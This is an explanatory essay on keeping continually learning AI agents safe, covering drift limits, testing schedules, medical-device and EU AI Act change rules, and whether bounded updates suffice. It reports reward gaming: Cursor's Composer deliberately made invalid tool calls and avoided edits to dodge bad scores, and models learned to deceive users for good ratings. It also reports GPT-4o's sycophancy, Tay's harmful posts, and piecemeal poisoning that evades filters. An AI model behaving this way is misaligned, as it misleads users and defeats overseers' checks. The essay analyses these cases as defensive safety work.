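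The sandbox records would then help train predictive monitors. A monitor would use an agent's current state and upcoming experiences to forecast the agent's later profile, and would estimate the forecast's uncertainty. A company could then pause CodeBot's learning before its refusals weakened too far. Bigelow and colleagues have already done a modest version of this at CL1, using a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour would change as evidence built up in its context window.

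Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this will work for every agent. Learning might be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences between two copies grow exponentially:

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

where δ₀ is the initial difference, t is the number of updates, and λ is the rate of growth. If differences double every ten updates, a gap of one part in a thousand becomes a complete mismatch after about a hundred. Measuring the agent a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another hundred updates.

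An agent may also have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that are hard to leave once the agent gets close to them. Its notes can create attractors, because each note shapes later ones. Every copy tested in a sandbox might move towards a harmless attractor, even though a rare series of events would lead to a dangerous one. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent may be an example, and a sandbox test of only 50 rounds would have missed its collapse.

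Evaluators can demonstrate either problem with a single example, but they can't rule it out, however many well-behaved trajectories they observe. Attackers increase the risk because they can search for the rare inputs that sandbox testing missed.

Pacchiardi and colleagues ran no experiments, so nobody knows how often these problems would arise in practice. They suggest that developers choose more predictable ways of learning. Under a contractive update rule, for example, two slightly different copies of an agent become more alike when they have the same experiences, whereas in a chaotic system they would grow further apart. Developers could also bound learning by stopping an agent from accumulating experience beyond the point where evaluators' forecasts are reliable.

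### How often to repeat the test

Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers should ideally test an agent after every update, but that this is infeasible for agents that learn often and separately for each user. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* also describes current tests as too expensive to run continually. In one of its scenarios, each Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute. This would create 720,000 versions a day, and testing each on 3,000 tasks would require more than two billion task runs a day.

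An agent that updates daily is easier to manage. Suppose it handles 1,000 real tasks a day for thirty days, and one bad update raises its unauthorised deletions from one a day (0.1% of tasks) to fifty (5%).

| When the company tests | Test tasks in thirty days | Effect of the bad update |
|---|---|---|
| Before releasing each update | 90,000 | The company stops it before release |
| Before releasing every seventh update | 12,000 | Up to six days in use and about 300 deletions |
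| When KL divergence from the tested checkpoint passes 0.02 nats | 3,000 each time the agent passes the limit | In use until the company has measured enough drift to trigger a test |

Testing every update would take three times as many tasks as the agent's real work. Testing only when the agent reaches a drift limit requires the least testing if that rarely happens, but the company has to keep comparing the agent with the tested checkpoint. This approach may also miss smaller changes. A rise in deletions to 5% adds about 0.15 nats of drift, well over the limit, but a rise to 1% adds only about 0.014. If nothing else about the agent changed, it could keep making ten unauthorised deletions a day without triggering a test. A company would probably do better to combine a drift limit with tests at fixed intervals.

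The company also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches the limit and passes the new test. If the company then measures drift from the new version, the agent's updates are bounded only between tests, and safety depends on how good those tests are.

Repeating the same test makes it less reliable. If learning stays on during testing, the agent may learn to pass the test. Switching learning off prevents this, but the developers still learn from the results. Suppose a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers keep adjusting and retesting it until it passes, but never fix the fault, they will more likely than not release a bad version within 14 attempts. Fresh test questions don't remove this risk, so the company should also count its failed attempts.

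Developers could run some quicker checks between full tests. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model stays consistent where it should. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes monitoring the internal features that produce refusals. Checking fifty known features after every batch of updates could be much faster than asking thousands of questions, and might reveal damage before it affects behaviour. But researchers developed the methods for finding these features on models that don't change, and they don't yet have mature ways to track the features as a model learns.

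### Frozen agents also go out of date

A test can become outdated even if the agent never changes, because its mix of tasks can change. Suppose the tested agent makes unauthorised deletions in 0.05% of ordinary tasks but in 5% of tasks that move a company's data to a new system. If such moves are 1% of its work, the overall rate is about 0.1%. If they become 20% of its work, the rate rises tenfold to about 1%, with no drift in the agent itself.

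Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that such changes are unavoidable. An agent's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. Conditions also change for outside reasons, people revise their goals, and situations arise that nobody foresaw during training. A frozen agent will therefore get worse unless people retrain it. Behdin and colleagues think an agent should keep learning if it still receives a trustworthy signal of how well it is doing.

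Two commercial systems have kept learning after release. Cursor Tab, which suggests code as programmers type, handles over 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. With this training, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, which added over $30 million in annual revenue. Before introducing it, Lyft ran extensive trials that alternated between the old and new systems.

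These are good reasons not to assume a frozen agent is safe, especially when outsiders keep discovering new security holes in software it was trained to recommend. They are weaker evidence that continuous learning is safer. Both examples mainly measured commercial performance on narrow tasks, where a bad suggestion or match does limited harm. The argument also depends on the company being able to trust the signal the agent learns from, but the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to earn good ratings by deceiving users.

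A company can also retrain its agent periodically and test each new version before releasing it. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining is a form of adaptation, but object that people usually have to judge when and how the agent should change. For safety, that human judgement may be worth some loss of performance. Their recommendations include continuous monitoring and a fallback version to switch to if the learning agent misbehaves.

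### How the law approves changes in advance

Medical device regulators can already allow some learning without a new application for every update. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

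In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they plan, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their effects. For example, a manufacturer of software that examines skin lesions might plan to retrain the model on new images so that it misses fewer cancers. The plan would state where the images will come from, how the manufacturer will test the new model, and what score it must reach before release. The 2024 edition includes "continuous learning", in which software makes the changes automatically. It also recommends that manufacturers keep test data separate from training data and tell users how the device has changed.

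The guidance isn't binding, but if a manufacturer departs from its authorised plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded". The FDA could then seize it or seek a court order against the manufacturer.

The law also limits how far unreviewed changes can accumulate from one device to the next. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, section 515C requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before those changes. The changed version can become a reference point only after the FDA clears it in a later submission. A company gets the same protection by measuring an agent's drift from its tested checkpoint instead of from yesterday's version.

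The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment under Article 43(4) of the Act as adopted in 2024 (reproduced by myctrl.tools in *Article 43.4*). The definition in Article 3(23) covers changes after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment (from the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that a change matters if it may affect the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

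Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the original assessment. The wording leaves open how specific the provider has to be. A statement that an agent will learn from feedback describes a method but gives little information about the result. On a natural reading, unbounded updates would have difficulty qualifying, because nobody can determine in advance where they will lead. A drift limit would give the provider something definite to document, though it would specify only how far the agent may change and not in what way.

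According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of learning systems must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This duty clearly applies to a recruitment tool that learns from its own past recommendations, but less clearly to an agent that learns from users' complaints to refuse fewer requests.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a law meant to simplify its application. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes for anyone who needs to apply these provisions. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so nobody yet knows how authorities will apply the exception for learning.

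### Can general-purpose agents use the same approach?

A plan works well for the skin-lesion software because the software does one job and the manufacturer can measure its errors. CodeBot's users may ask it to do almost anything. Its developer could plan for it to learn each customer's coding style, but could hardly list everything else that might change, because training on one subject sometimes affects behaviour on others.

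The developer could instead write the plan around what must stay the same. The plan might set a minimum refusal rate for malware requests, a limit on drift from the tested checkpoint, and an automatic pause in learning if the agent breaches either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly suggests logging what the agent has learned and setting drift limits that trigger a new evaluation. Such a plan would be easier to write than a full list of changes, but it would protect only the behaviours the developer thought to include.

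Existing law may not require even that. Coding assistants don't generally fall within the AI Act's high-risk uses, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that some of the Act's provisions, like those of California's SB 53, apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That amount roughly indicates what a model can do at release, but it is less useful if a model below the threshold can gain dangerous abilities through use.

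Responsibility is also harder to assign than it is for a medical device, whose manufacturer answers for changes under the plan. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that carefully prevents its model from discriminating by race, and a software company that adapts the model for insurers. Over months of use, an insurance agent unintentionally teaches the tool to discriminate. The developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns, and the insurance agent who caused the change is least able to detect or prevent it.

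If every user's copy learns separately, regulators may want to examine individual copies or restrict how developers allow models to change. Examining copies is easier if they all run on the developer's servers. But examining them could mean continuously monitoring what people do with their agents, which Wilf-Townsend warns would raise real privacy concerns.

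## Can agents with bounded updates do the work?

A company has little reason to let its agent drift without limit if an agent that stays close to its tested checkpoint does the job equally well. Much of the risk therefore depends on the capability gap, which is how much better agents perform with unbounded updates than with bounded ones. This gap may vary by type of work. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the Aether researchers find it plausible that bounded, legible updates will be enough for most white-collar jobs. They think some of the hardest work, such as mathematics or cancer research, might need unbounded changes to the weights.

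Most of the debate is about whether an agent can learn enough while its weights stay frozen, which is a simpler question than whether bounded updates are enough. Freezing the weights doesn't by itself bound the updates, because the notes an agent keeps can also make it behave very differently from its tested checkpoint. But an agent that needs only notes is easier to keep within bounds.

### Notes, long contexts and new models

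In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay argues that agents can learn on the job without a theoretical breakthrough. After each task, the agent writes short memories and detailed documentation. The memories, such as the fact that a company wants its emails in German, stay in the context window during every later task. The documentation goes into files that the agent opens when it needs them.

The context window will eventually fill up, but perhaps not soon. HunterJay imagines a window of a million tokens, with half reserved for the current task. An agent that does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of memories from each would fill the other half in 50 days. He considers this pessimistic, because most memories can just point to a file. The agent in the earlier example, which saved twenty 50-word notes a day, would take about ten months.

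By then the developer will probably have released a new model, which can inherit the notes and rewrite them more compactly. HunterJay separates the information an agent needs for a job from its general ability to reason and solve problems. Notes provide the information but can't supply the general ability, which the developer's regular training improves in each new model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that notes are also more practical, because a company that trains its lessons into a model's weights has to repeat the training whenever a better model comes out, or stay one model behind. In February 2026 he predicted that skills and context would be good enough, and that this would be clear within the year. With the year almost over, note-keeping agents are common products, but people still disagree about whether they are good enough.

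The policy analyst Dean Ball changed his mind in the same month after using Claude Opus 4.6 for coding. When he gave it a complex project, it searched his earlier projects and found, for example, that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months before. A human engineer picks up the same sort of knowledge over weeks on the job. But this is one user's experience, and it shows an agent finding a useful fact rather than getting steadily better at its work.

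The economist Samuel Hammond attributes how much models can learn from context to the intermediate results they store. A language model stores these results for every token it reads and uses them to predict the next one. They make the model behave as if its weights had changed, although the weights stay the same. Hammond concludes that learning in context is "(almost) all you need", at least while companies keep releasing smarter models every few months.

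### Where this works for office jobs

Much of what a new employee learns is information, such as who approves a refund or which tests need a fresh database. An agent can keep this kind of information in notes, and training the model on its work instead is unattractive. HunterJay points out that a day's or even a month's record of one person's work is a tiny amount of training data. Office work also rarely produces an automatic score that training could use. Cursor's code-suggestion model learns from hundreds of millions of requests a day, but an agent in one firm's accounts department would have far less to learn from.

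Current agents write and use notes poorly. To write a good note, an agent has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself doesn't, and how that copy will react to the wording. HunterJay found that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, kept bringing up saved notes in conversations where they were irrelevant.

He suggested training for this directly. One copy of a model would finish a task and write notes, other copies would receive them, and the reward would depend on how well all the copies performed. About a tenth of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, to teach the model when to ignore its notes, and a penalty would keep the notes short. He hadn't tried this, and he warned that it might produce dense notes that people find hard to read, which would remove much of the reason for preferring notes.

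Judgement is harder to write down than information. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of an AI video editor that would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a person would after six months. His median forecast for when AI would learn this well across white-collar work was 2032. An agent could keep a note that he dislikes slow openings, and a folder of before-and-after edits that illustrate this, but neither guarantees that it will recognise a slow opening in a new video.

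New models may not help with skills that only one company needs. If a bank's software is written in a programming language the bank invented in the 1980s, the AI developer's next model may be no better at that language than the last. The agent could keep the manual in its files, but it might still have to keep looking things up and never become fluent.

### Learning one subject after another

Harrington and colleagues tested eight learning methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Two change only text. GEPA prompts a language model to write better instructions based on the results of earlier attempts, while ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Four methods train all the weights. SFT trains the model to imitate good answers, SDFT also pulls it towards its previous version, and GRPO and SDPO train it on its own attempts. The other two, Cartridges and In-place TTT, make small or temporary additions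 to the model.

| Test | Text only | Training all the weights | Small or temporary additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, then financial questions, then biology | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three | No steady improvement |
| Facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia | GEPA learned the most new facts but damaged unchanged ones | GRPO learned some new facts without that damage; SDFT damaged unchanged facts more than GEPA did | Little effect |
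| Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | Accuracy fell on future years | SDFT rose to about 62% on future years; GRPO got worse | Cartridges stayed at about 55% to 58% |

A fourth test was closer to office work. Agents carried out chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular email. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger agent's successful work raised its rate from zero to 40.0%. The two methods used different models, and only the second used a stronger agent's work, so the figures don't show which method is better. Neither method did well on long chains, and the trained model completed only 6.7% of those with ten steps.

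Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of their settings. But both text methods carried a single prompt or playbook from one subject to the next, so lessons about biology could displace lessons about finance. A real office agent could keep each subject's lessons in a separate file.

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) tests a similar idea but develops a repertoire of prompts instead of a single one. It uses the same three subjects in the same order. The table shows how many points the score changed.

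| Method | Gain on finance | Gain on biology | Change on earlier subjects after biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one prompt | +30.5 | +4.6 | −11.8 |
| GRPO, trained weights | +39.5 | +20.6 | −8.3 |
| Repertoire of prompts | +44.6 | +19.5 | −0.3 |

Agents using the repertoire learned about as much as agents with trained weights and forgot far less. The researchers were testing their own method on three short tasks, so this is only modest evidence that text is enough. But it shows that the forgetting in the earlier experiment may have come from how the agents organised their text rather than from a general weakness of text.

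The benchmark is also a harsh test of HunterJay's argument because it uses a small model, and the argument relies on models becoming clever enough to write good notes. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings might differ for larger models or models that reason before answering. They also compared kinds of update rather than limits on drift. SDFT and GRPO both discourage departures from an earlier model, so the results don't show what unrestrained learning could achieve.

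### Readable instructions as a way to learn skills

Prompts can hold lessons from an agent's mistakes as well as facts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that language is often a richer medium for learning than a score. When an agent fails a task, a written explanation can identify the mistake, while a score shows only that the agent did badly. Reinforcement learning often needs thousands of attempts to learn a new task, so learning from text has an advantage when attempts are expensive.

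In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to optimise prompts in three settings where the scoring rule had a loophole. One model attempted the tasks, and another saw the attempts and scores and proposed better instructions. After many rounds, the instructions described the loopholes in plain English. A person could delete those lines and keep the useful ones. Biddulph and Carroll expect similar benefits from optimising the software around a model.

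A company could therefore let an agent practise against a reward without changing its weights. But the method can teach only what the optimising model can put into words and the working model can carry out from those words. People can't learn to hit a good tennis serve just by reading a description of one, and some of a model's skills may be just as hard to learn from instructions.

### Training on one hard problem

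Weight updates have had their best results on hard problems that can be scored automatically. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on a single problem while it was trying to solve it. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 512 candidate solutions, a program scored them, and training adjusted a rank-32 adapter. The full run of 25,600 attempts cost about $500.

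The training favoured the best attempts rather than the average, because a discovery needs only one excellent solution. The method also kept earlier solutions and reused promising ones as starting points. The table compares the results with the same model's best results from the same number of attempts with frozen weights.

| Problem | Best human result | Frozen weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
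| Bound in a number theory problem posed by Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Run time of a program for graphics chips, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 2,061 | 1,203 |
| Fishing-net design contest, points | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Production scheduling contest, points | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data, score | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

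The trained model beat the frozen one every time, but the margin varied widely and was close to zero on the cell data. In the scheduling contest, a rival system that used stronger frozen models scored 848,373,282, within 0.005% of the trained model's score. A better base model can therefore make up for a lack of training on the problem, as HunterJay would expect. The trained model also did not set a record on a second kind of chip program or on one of the mathematical inequalities.

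A further comparison on the chip program separated the effect of training from that of reusing earlier solutions. With neither, the best program took 5,352 microseconds. Training alone reduced this to 5,274, while reusing earlier solutions with frozen weights reduced it to 2,061. Together they reduced it to 1,203. Reusing stored text therefore produced most of the speedup, but training made that text considerably more useful. Each figure comes from the best program in one run, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might improve the weaker versions.

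*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for changing weights. In the system it describes, one language model reviews an agent's work and decides whether to rewrite the agent's software or train its weights. In all three tests, the reviewing model began with the software and switched to the weights once progress stalled.

| Task | Starting agent | After software changes | After software and weight changes |
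|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 criminal charges in Chinese law | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Run time of a program for graphics chips, in microseconds | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Removing noise from cell data, score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

In the chip result, the software-only agent's program took 12,483 microseconds, about twelve times as long as the program produced with weight changes. The slow time is due more to a weak search than to a limit of frozen weights, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already reached 2,061 microseconds on the same kind of program with the same model and frozen weights.

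The improvement on cell data is also less decisive than it looks. After training, the agent added two lines of code that rounded its estimates to whole numbers and removed negative ones, since a cell can't contain a negative number of molecules. Hebbar and colleagues present this as something the software-only agent never found. But anyone could write the idea in a note, so an agent with frozen weights could use it once a trained agent had found it.

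In the legal test, Hebbar and colleagues say they scored training attempts on the test cases, so part of the rise to 70.1% may come from tuning to those cases. They work for Hexo Labs, which built the system. They warn that an agent whose software and weights both adapt to one fixed scorer may do worse on anything the scorer doesn't measure.

A tight limit on drift would restrict how much even the software-only legal agent could improve. If the starting agent were the tested checkpoint, the earlier limit of 0.02 nats per task would let its accuracy rise from 13.5% to only about 21%. The agent reached 50% without changing its weights, but that accuracy requires a divergence of at least 0.38 nats per case. A developer could reduce this gap by allowing more drift on legal classification than on requests for malicious code, for example.

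### Research that builds new fields

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the human brain, doubts that notes can support what he calls open-ended continual learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes his argument. His example is humanity, which since 30,000 BC has invented fields of knowledge and used them to invent more. An AI system would have to do the same without human input, given enough time.

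Byrnes believes that language models can't do this. If they can, he would argue that they have to keep updating their weights to do it. Language models already struggle with large bodies of interconnected ideas when their original training included nothing similar. An agent that relied on its context window would eventually have centuries of such ideas in that window and none in its weights.

Long contexts let an agent look things up quickly, which is why they work well for office procedures. They may help less with a subject in which each idea depends on many others. A bright person from 1600 who was given a modern library and asked for a new result in quantum chemistry could look up any page, but would need years of study before the pages made sense together.

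If Byrnes's first claim is right and language models can't do open-ended research at all, unbounded updates won't help them do it, so this kind of research creates no capability gap between bounded and unbounded language-model agents. A gap appears only if his first claim is wrong and his second is right. Byrnes bases both claims on general experience with language models, not on an experiment.

The test-time results don't settle this question. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave their model well-defined problems with a score that rose gradually as solutions improved, and they say the method doesn't yet work when an answer is simply right or wrong, or can't be checked automatically. Inventing a field also includes deciding which problems are worth solving, which their model didn't have to do. But most cancer researchers work within existing fields, so a great deal of valuable research could lie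 between an office job and Byrnes's extreme case.

New models could partly solve this problem too. A developer could train each one on the discoveries of the last, so that new ideas entered the weights in rounds, with safety tests in between. But this would be slow. If a new field needed ten rounds and each took HunterJay's 50 days, the process would take about 16 months. An agent that trained itself every night might need much less time, which would matter to a laboratory racing to cure a disease or beat a rival.

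HunterJay accepts that there is no sharp boundary between his scheme and learning in the weights. If the time between new models shrank from 50 days to an hour, the two would be the same in practice.

Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, thinks learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. If researchers find a reliable way to move lessons from the context window into the weights, the argument that notes are the only practical option will be much weaker, although notes might still be good enough for most jobs.

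### Designs between frozen and freely changing weights

Developers have options between frozen weights and weights that change without limit. Several designs let an agent learn by updating its weights but restrict where those updates apply or how long they last.

| Design | Work it could cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small module that stores documents, such as a Cartridge | Jobs that keep returning to the same long manuals or records | Did little to teach new tasks in Harrington and colleagues' tests |
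| Removable adapter for one job | Specialised, repetitive work with plenty of feedback, such as analysing contracts | The company may have to retrain it for each new base model |
| Adapter that the developer discards after one problem | Problems with an automatic score, such as speeding up a program | Only the solution carries over to the next problem |
| Regular retraining, with tests before each release | Knowledge that has to build up over months | Learning waits for the tests |

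A removable adapter might suit the bank with its own programming language. The bank could train the adapter on years of existing code and load it only for work in that language. Its other agents would keep using the tested checkpoint. Removing the adapter would undo the changes to the weights, but while the adapter was in use, its small size wouldn't bound the agent's behaviour.

Discarding the adapter after each problem goes further, because changes to the weights can't build up from one problem to the next. They could still become large during a single run. A developer could deal with this by running the agent in a closed environment and letting out only its solution, which people can inspect. For example, the organisers of the chip programming competition reviewed the trained model's program after it had passed every automatic check, and noted that its use of less precise numbers could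 cause trouble in full-scale use.

Hammond expects something between an adapter and regular retraining. At the end of a session, a separate program would turn what the model had stored in context into a small change to its weights. Probes would then check that the new model still matched the old one, and the next session would start with the new model and an empty context. This could work for jobs with too many lessons to fit in any context window. It would count as bounded only if the developer compared every version with the tested checkpoint.

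## Will competition push companies to sell agents that learn without limits?

Notes or a removable adapter may be enough for most customers, but companies that sell agents also have to consider what their rivals offer. The best evidence on how they might respond comes from companies that already train products on customers' behaviour and from two cases in which users' feedback made a product worse.

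### How Cursor trains on its customers' behaviour

Cursor's code-suggestion model, Tab, learns from whether programmers accept what it shows. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

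0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when its chance of being accepted is at least 25%. Cursor's real formula also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code. Under the simplified formula, code that the programmer accepts gets the same reward whether or not it has a security hole.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs and needs more informative feedback. Jackson and colleagues described its training cycle in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights and runs the new version through several sets of tests, including CursorBench. If the tests show no significant loss of performance, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

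Developers usually train coding agents on simulated jobs. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder, so Cursor trains on data from real customers. Cursor works quickly so that the data comes from the version being trained, which makes training more reliable. With older data, training is more likely to strengthen a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

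In a trial with Composer 1.5, the training made users 2.28% more likely to keep the agent's edits and 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. It also reduced delays by 10.3%, but none of these figures measures safety.

Jackson and colleagues also report two ways in which Composer learned to avoid bad scores. The first involved invalid requests to tools, such as a garbled command to read a file. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained one, so Composer learned to make them on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures.

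The other, subtler fault was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, much as Cohen and colleagues' teacher learned to stay silent. A good agent should sometimes ask, but this reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and it made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

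Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with live training, but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. This is a good argument about faults that annoy users, but complaints offer much less protection against faults that users like or can't see.

The tests before release could also miss a gradual decline because, according to Jackson and colleagues, they are meant to catch a new version that is worse than the previous one. A five-hour cycle allows up to 144 versions in thirty days. If each version lost 0.5% of its predecessor's score on some safety test, a drop small enough to look like chance, the score would fall by about half over 144 versions. Jackson and colleagues mention no comparison with a fixed checkpoint, which would limit the total change.

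Releasing a new model may limit an agent's learning, even if the developer doesn't intend it to. Cursor says it built Composer 2.5 on the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A model built from an old checkpoint does not inherit any drift its predecessor picked up, unless the developer trains it on the same customers' reactions.

### When users reward the wrong thing

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from the people who talked to it, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Some of them sent it racist and sexist messages, and it began to post similar ones. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. The company blamed a coordinated attack.

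Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its fame suggests. Many of its worst tweets came from users who told it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft never made clear whether Tay had learned to do this or was built to. But not all the tweets were repetitions. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up.

Microsoft also had some reason for confidence, because Xiaoice, a similar chatbot it ran in China, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. But that record evidently wasn't much of a guide to what a different group of users would do.

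In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, though nobody had attacked it. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept this behaviour in check.

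OpenAI had scrutinized the update much more than five hours would allow. Its scores on OpenAI's standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

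OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

GPT-4o wasn't fully learning on the job, because OpenAI chose the training data, made one update and kept the old version. The case is closer to Cursor's cycle than to an agent that trains itself every night, but it is strong evidence that a trial with users can't catch a fault that users enjoy, and that other tests catch it only if someone has thought to look for it. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admitted that it paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of the model changes over time. A five-hour cycle has the same weakness, since most of its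 feedback arrives within an hour.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, to test for sycophancy, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early. A one-week trial with volunteers would last as long as 33 of Cursor's cycles, so a company that adopted it would lose most of the speed that makes live training attractive.

### One user, one firm or every customer

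In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan asks how many models there will be, how often they will update, and how large the updates will be. GPT-4o was one model with five major updates in its first year or so. Composer is also one model, but it can update several times a day, presumably by a small amount each time. In one of Chan's scenarios, half the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives. That would be roughly three billion models, and nobody knows how much each would change.

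| Who receives the update | Example | Number of separate models | Who could notice a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer | GPT-4o's April 2025 update | One | Millions of users, journalists and the developer |
| One firm | A law firm's model trained on its own work | Thousands | Staff who compare answers, and the developer if the firm allows it |
| One user | A personal assistant | Up to billions | Often only the user, who may like the fault |

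An update that reaches every customer can do the most damage, but it is also the easiest to detect and reverse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Suppose an update causes a harmful reply in one conversation in 10,000, and each person has one conversation a week. The model would give 50,000 harmful replies in the first week, and users would probably report a few. If the same fault appeared in the assistant of a single user who had 20 conversations a week, it would cause a harmful reply about once in ten years. Across billions of assistants, harmful replies could still be common, but the faults might differ from one assistant to the next, so nobody would see a pattern.

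Trials are also impractical with small groups. If programmers keep 80% of an agent's edits, a company would need roughly 7,500 edits from each of the two versions to reliably detect a change as small as the 2.28% that Cursor reported. A thousand programmers who each request 20 edits a day would supply enough in a day, but one programmer would need about three years.

Learning for one firm lies between these extremes. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. In Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan imagines a law firm whose model learns from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to a junior's draft. In time the model might find the limits of what the law permits better than any general-purpose model could, but it might also become exceptionally good at finding loopholes for criminals. The firm's lawyers would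 see the first skill every day and might never encounter the second in their work.

A user who wants to teach an agent something dangerous would also be harder to catch. Companies that let customers retrain a model today can scan all the training examples first. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a malicious user could instead show a learning agent the same material one piece at a time, and each piece might look harmless to a filter.

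Chan thinks these difficulties could hold back deployment. A cautious company might decline to sell an agent it can't test. But somebody loses out from that caution, and an example is the easiest way to see who.

### When is lifting the limit worth the risk?

All the figures in this example are invented. A company earns $10 billion a year in revenue from agents with bounded updates. If it lifted the limit, it would face a 2% chance each year of a serious incident that would cost it $5 billion in compensation and lost business. The expected cost is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million a year, so a 1% increase in revenue would cover it. If half of the extra revenue went toward running the agents, the company would need an increase of 2%.

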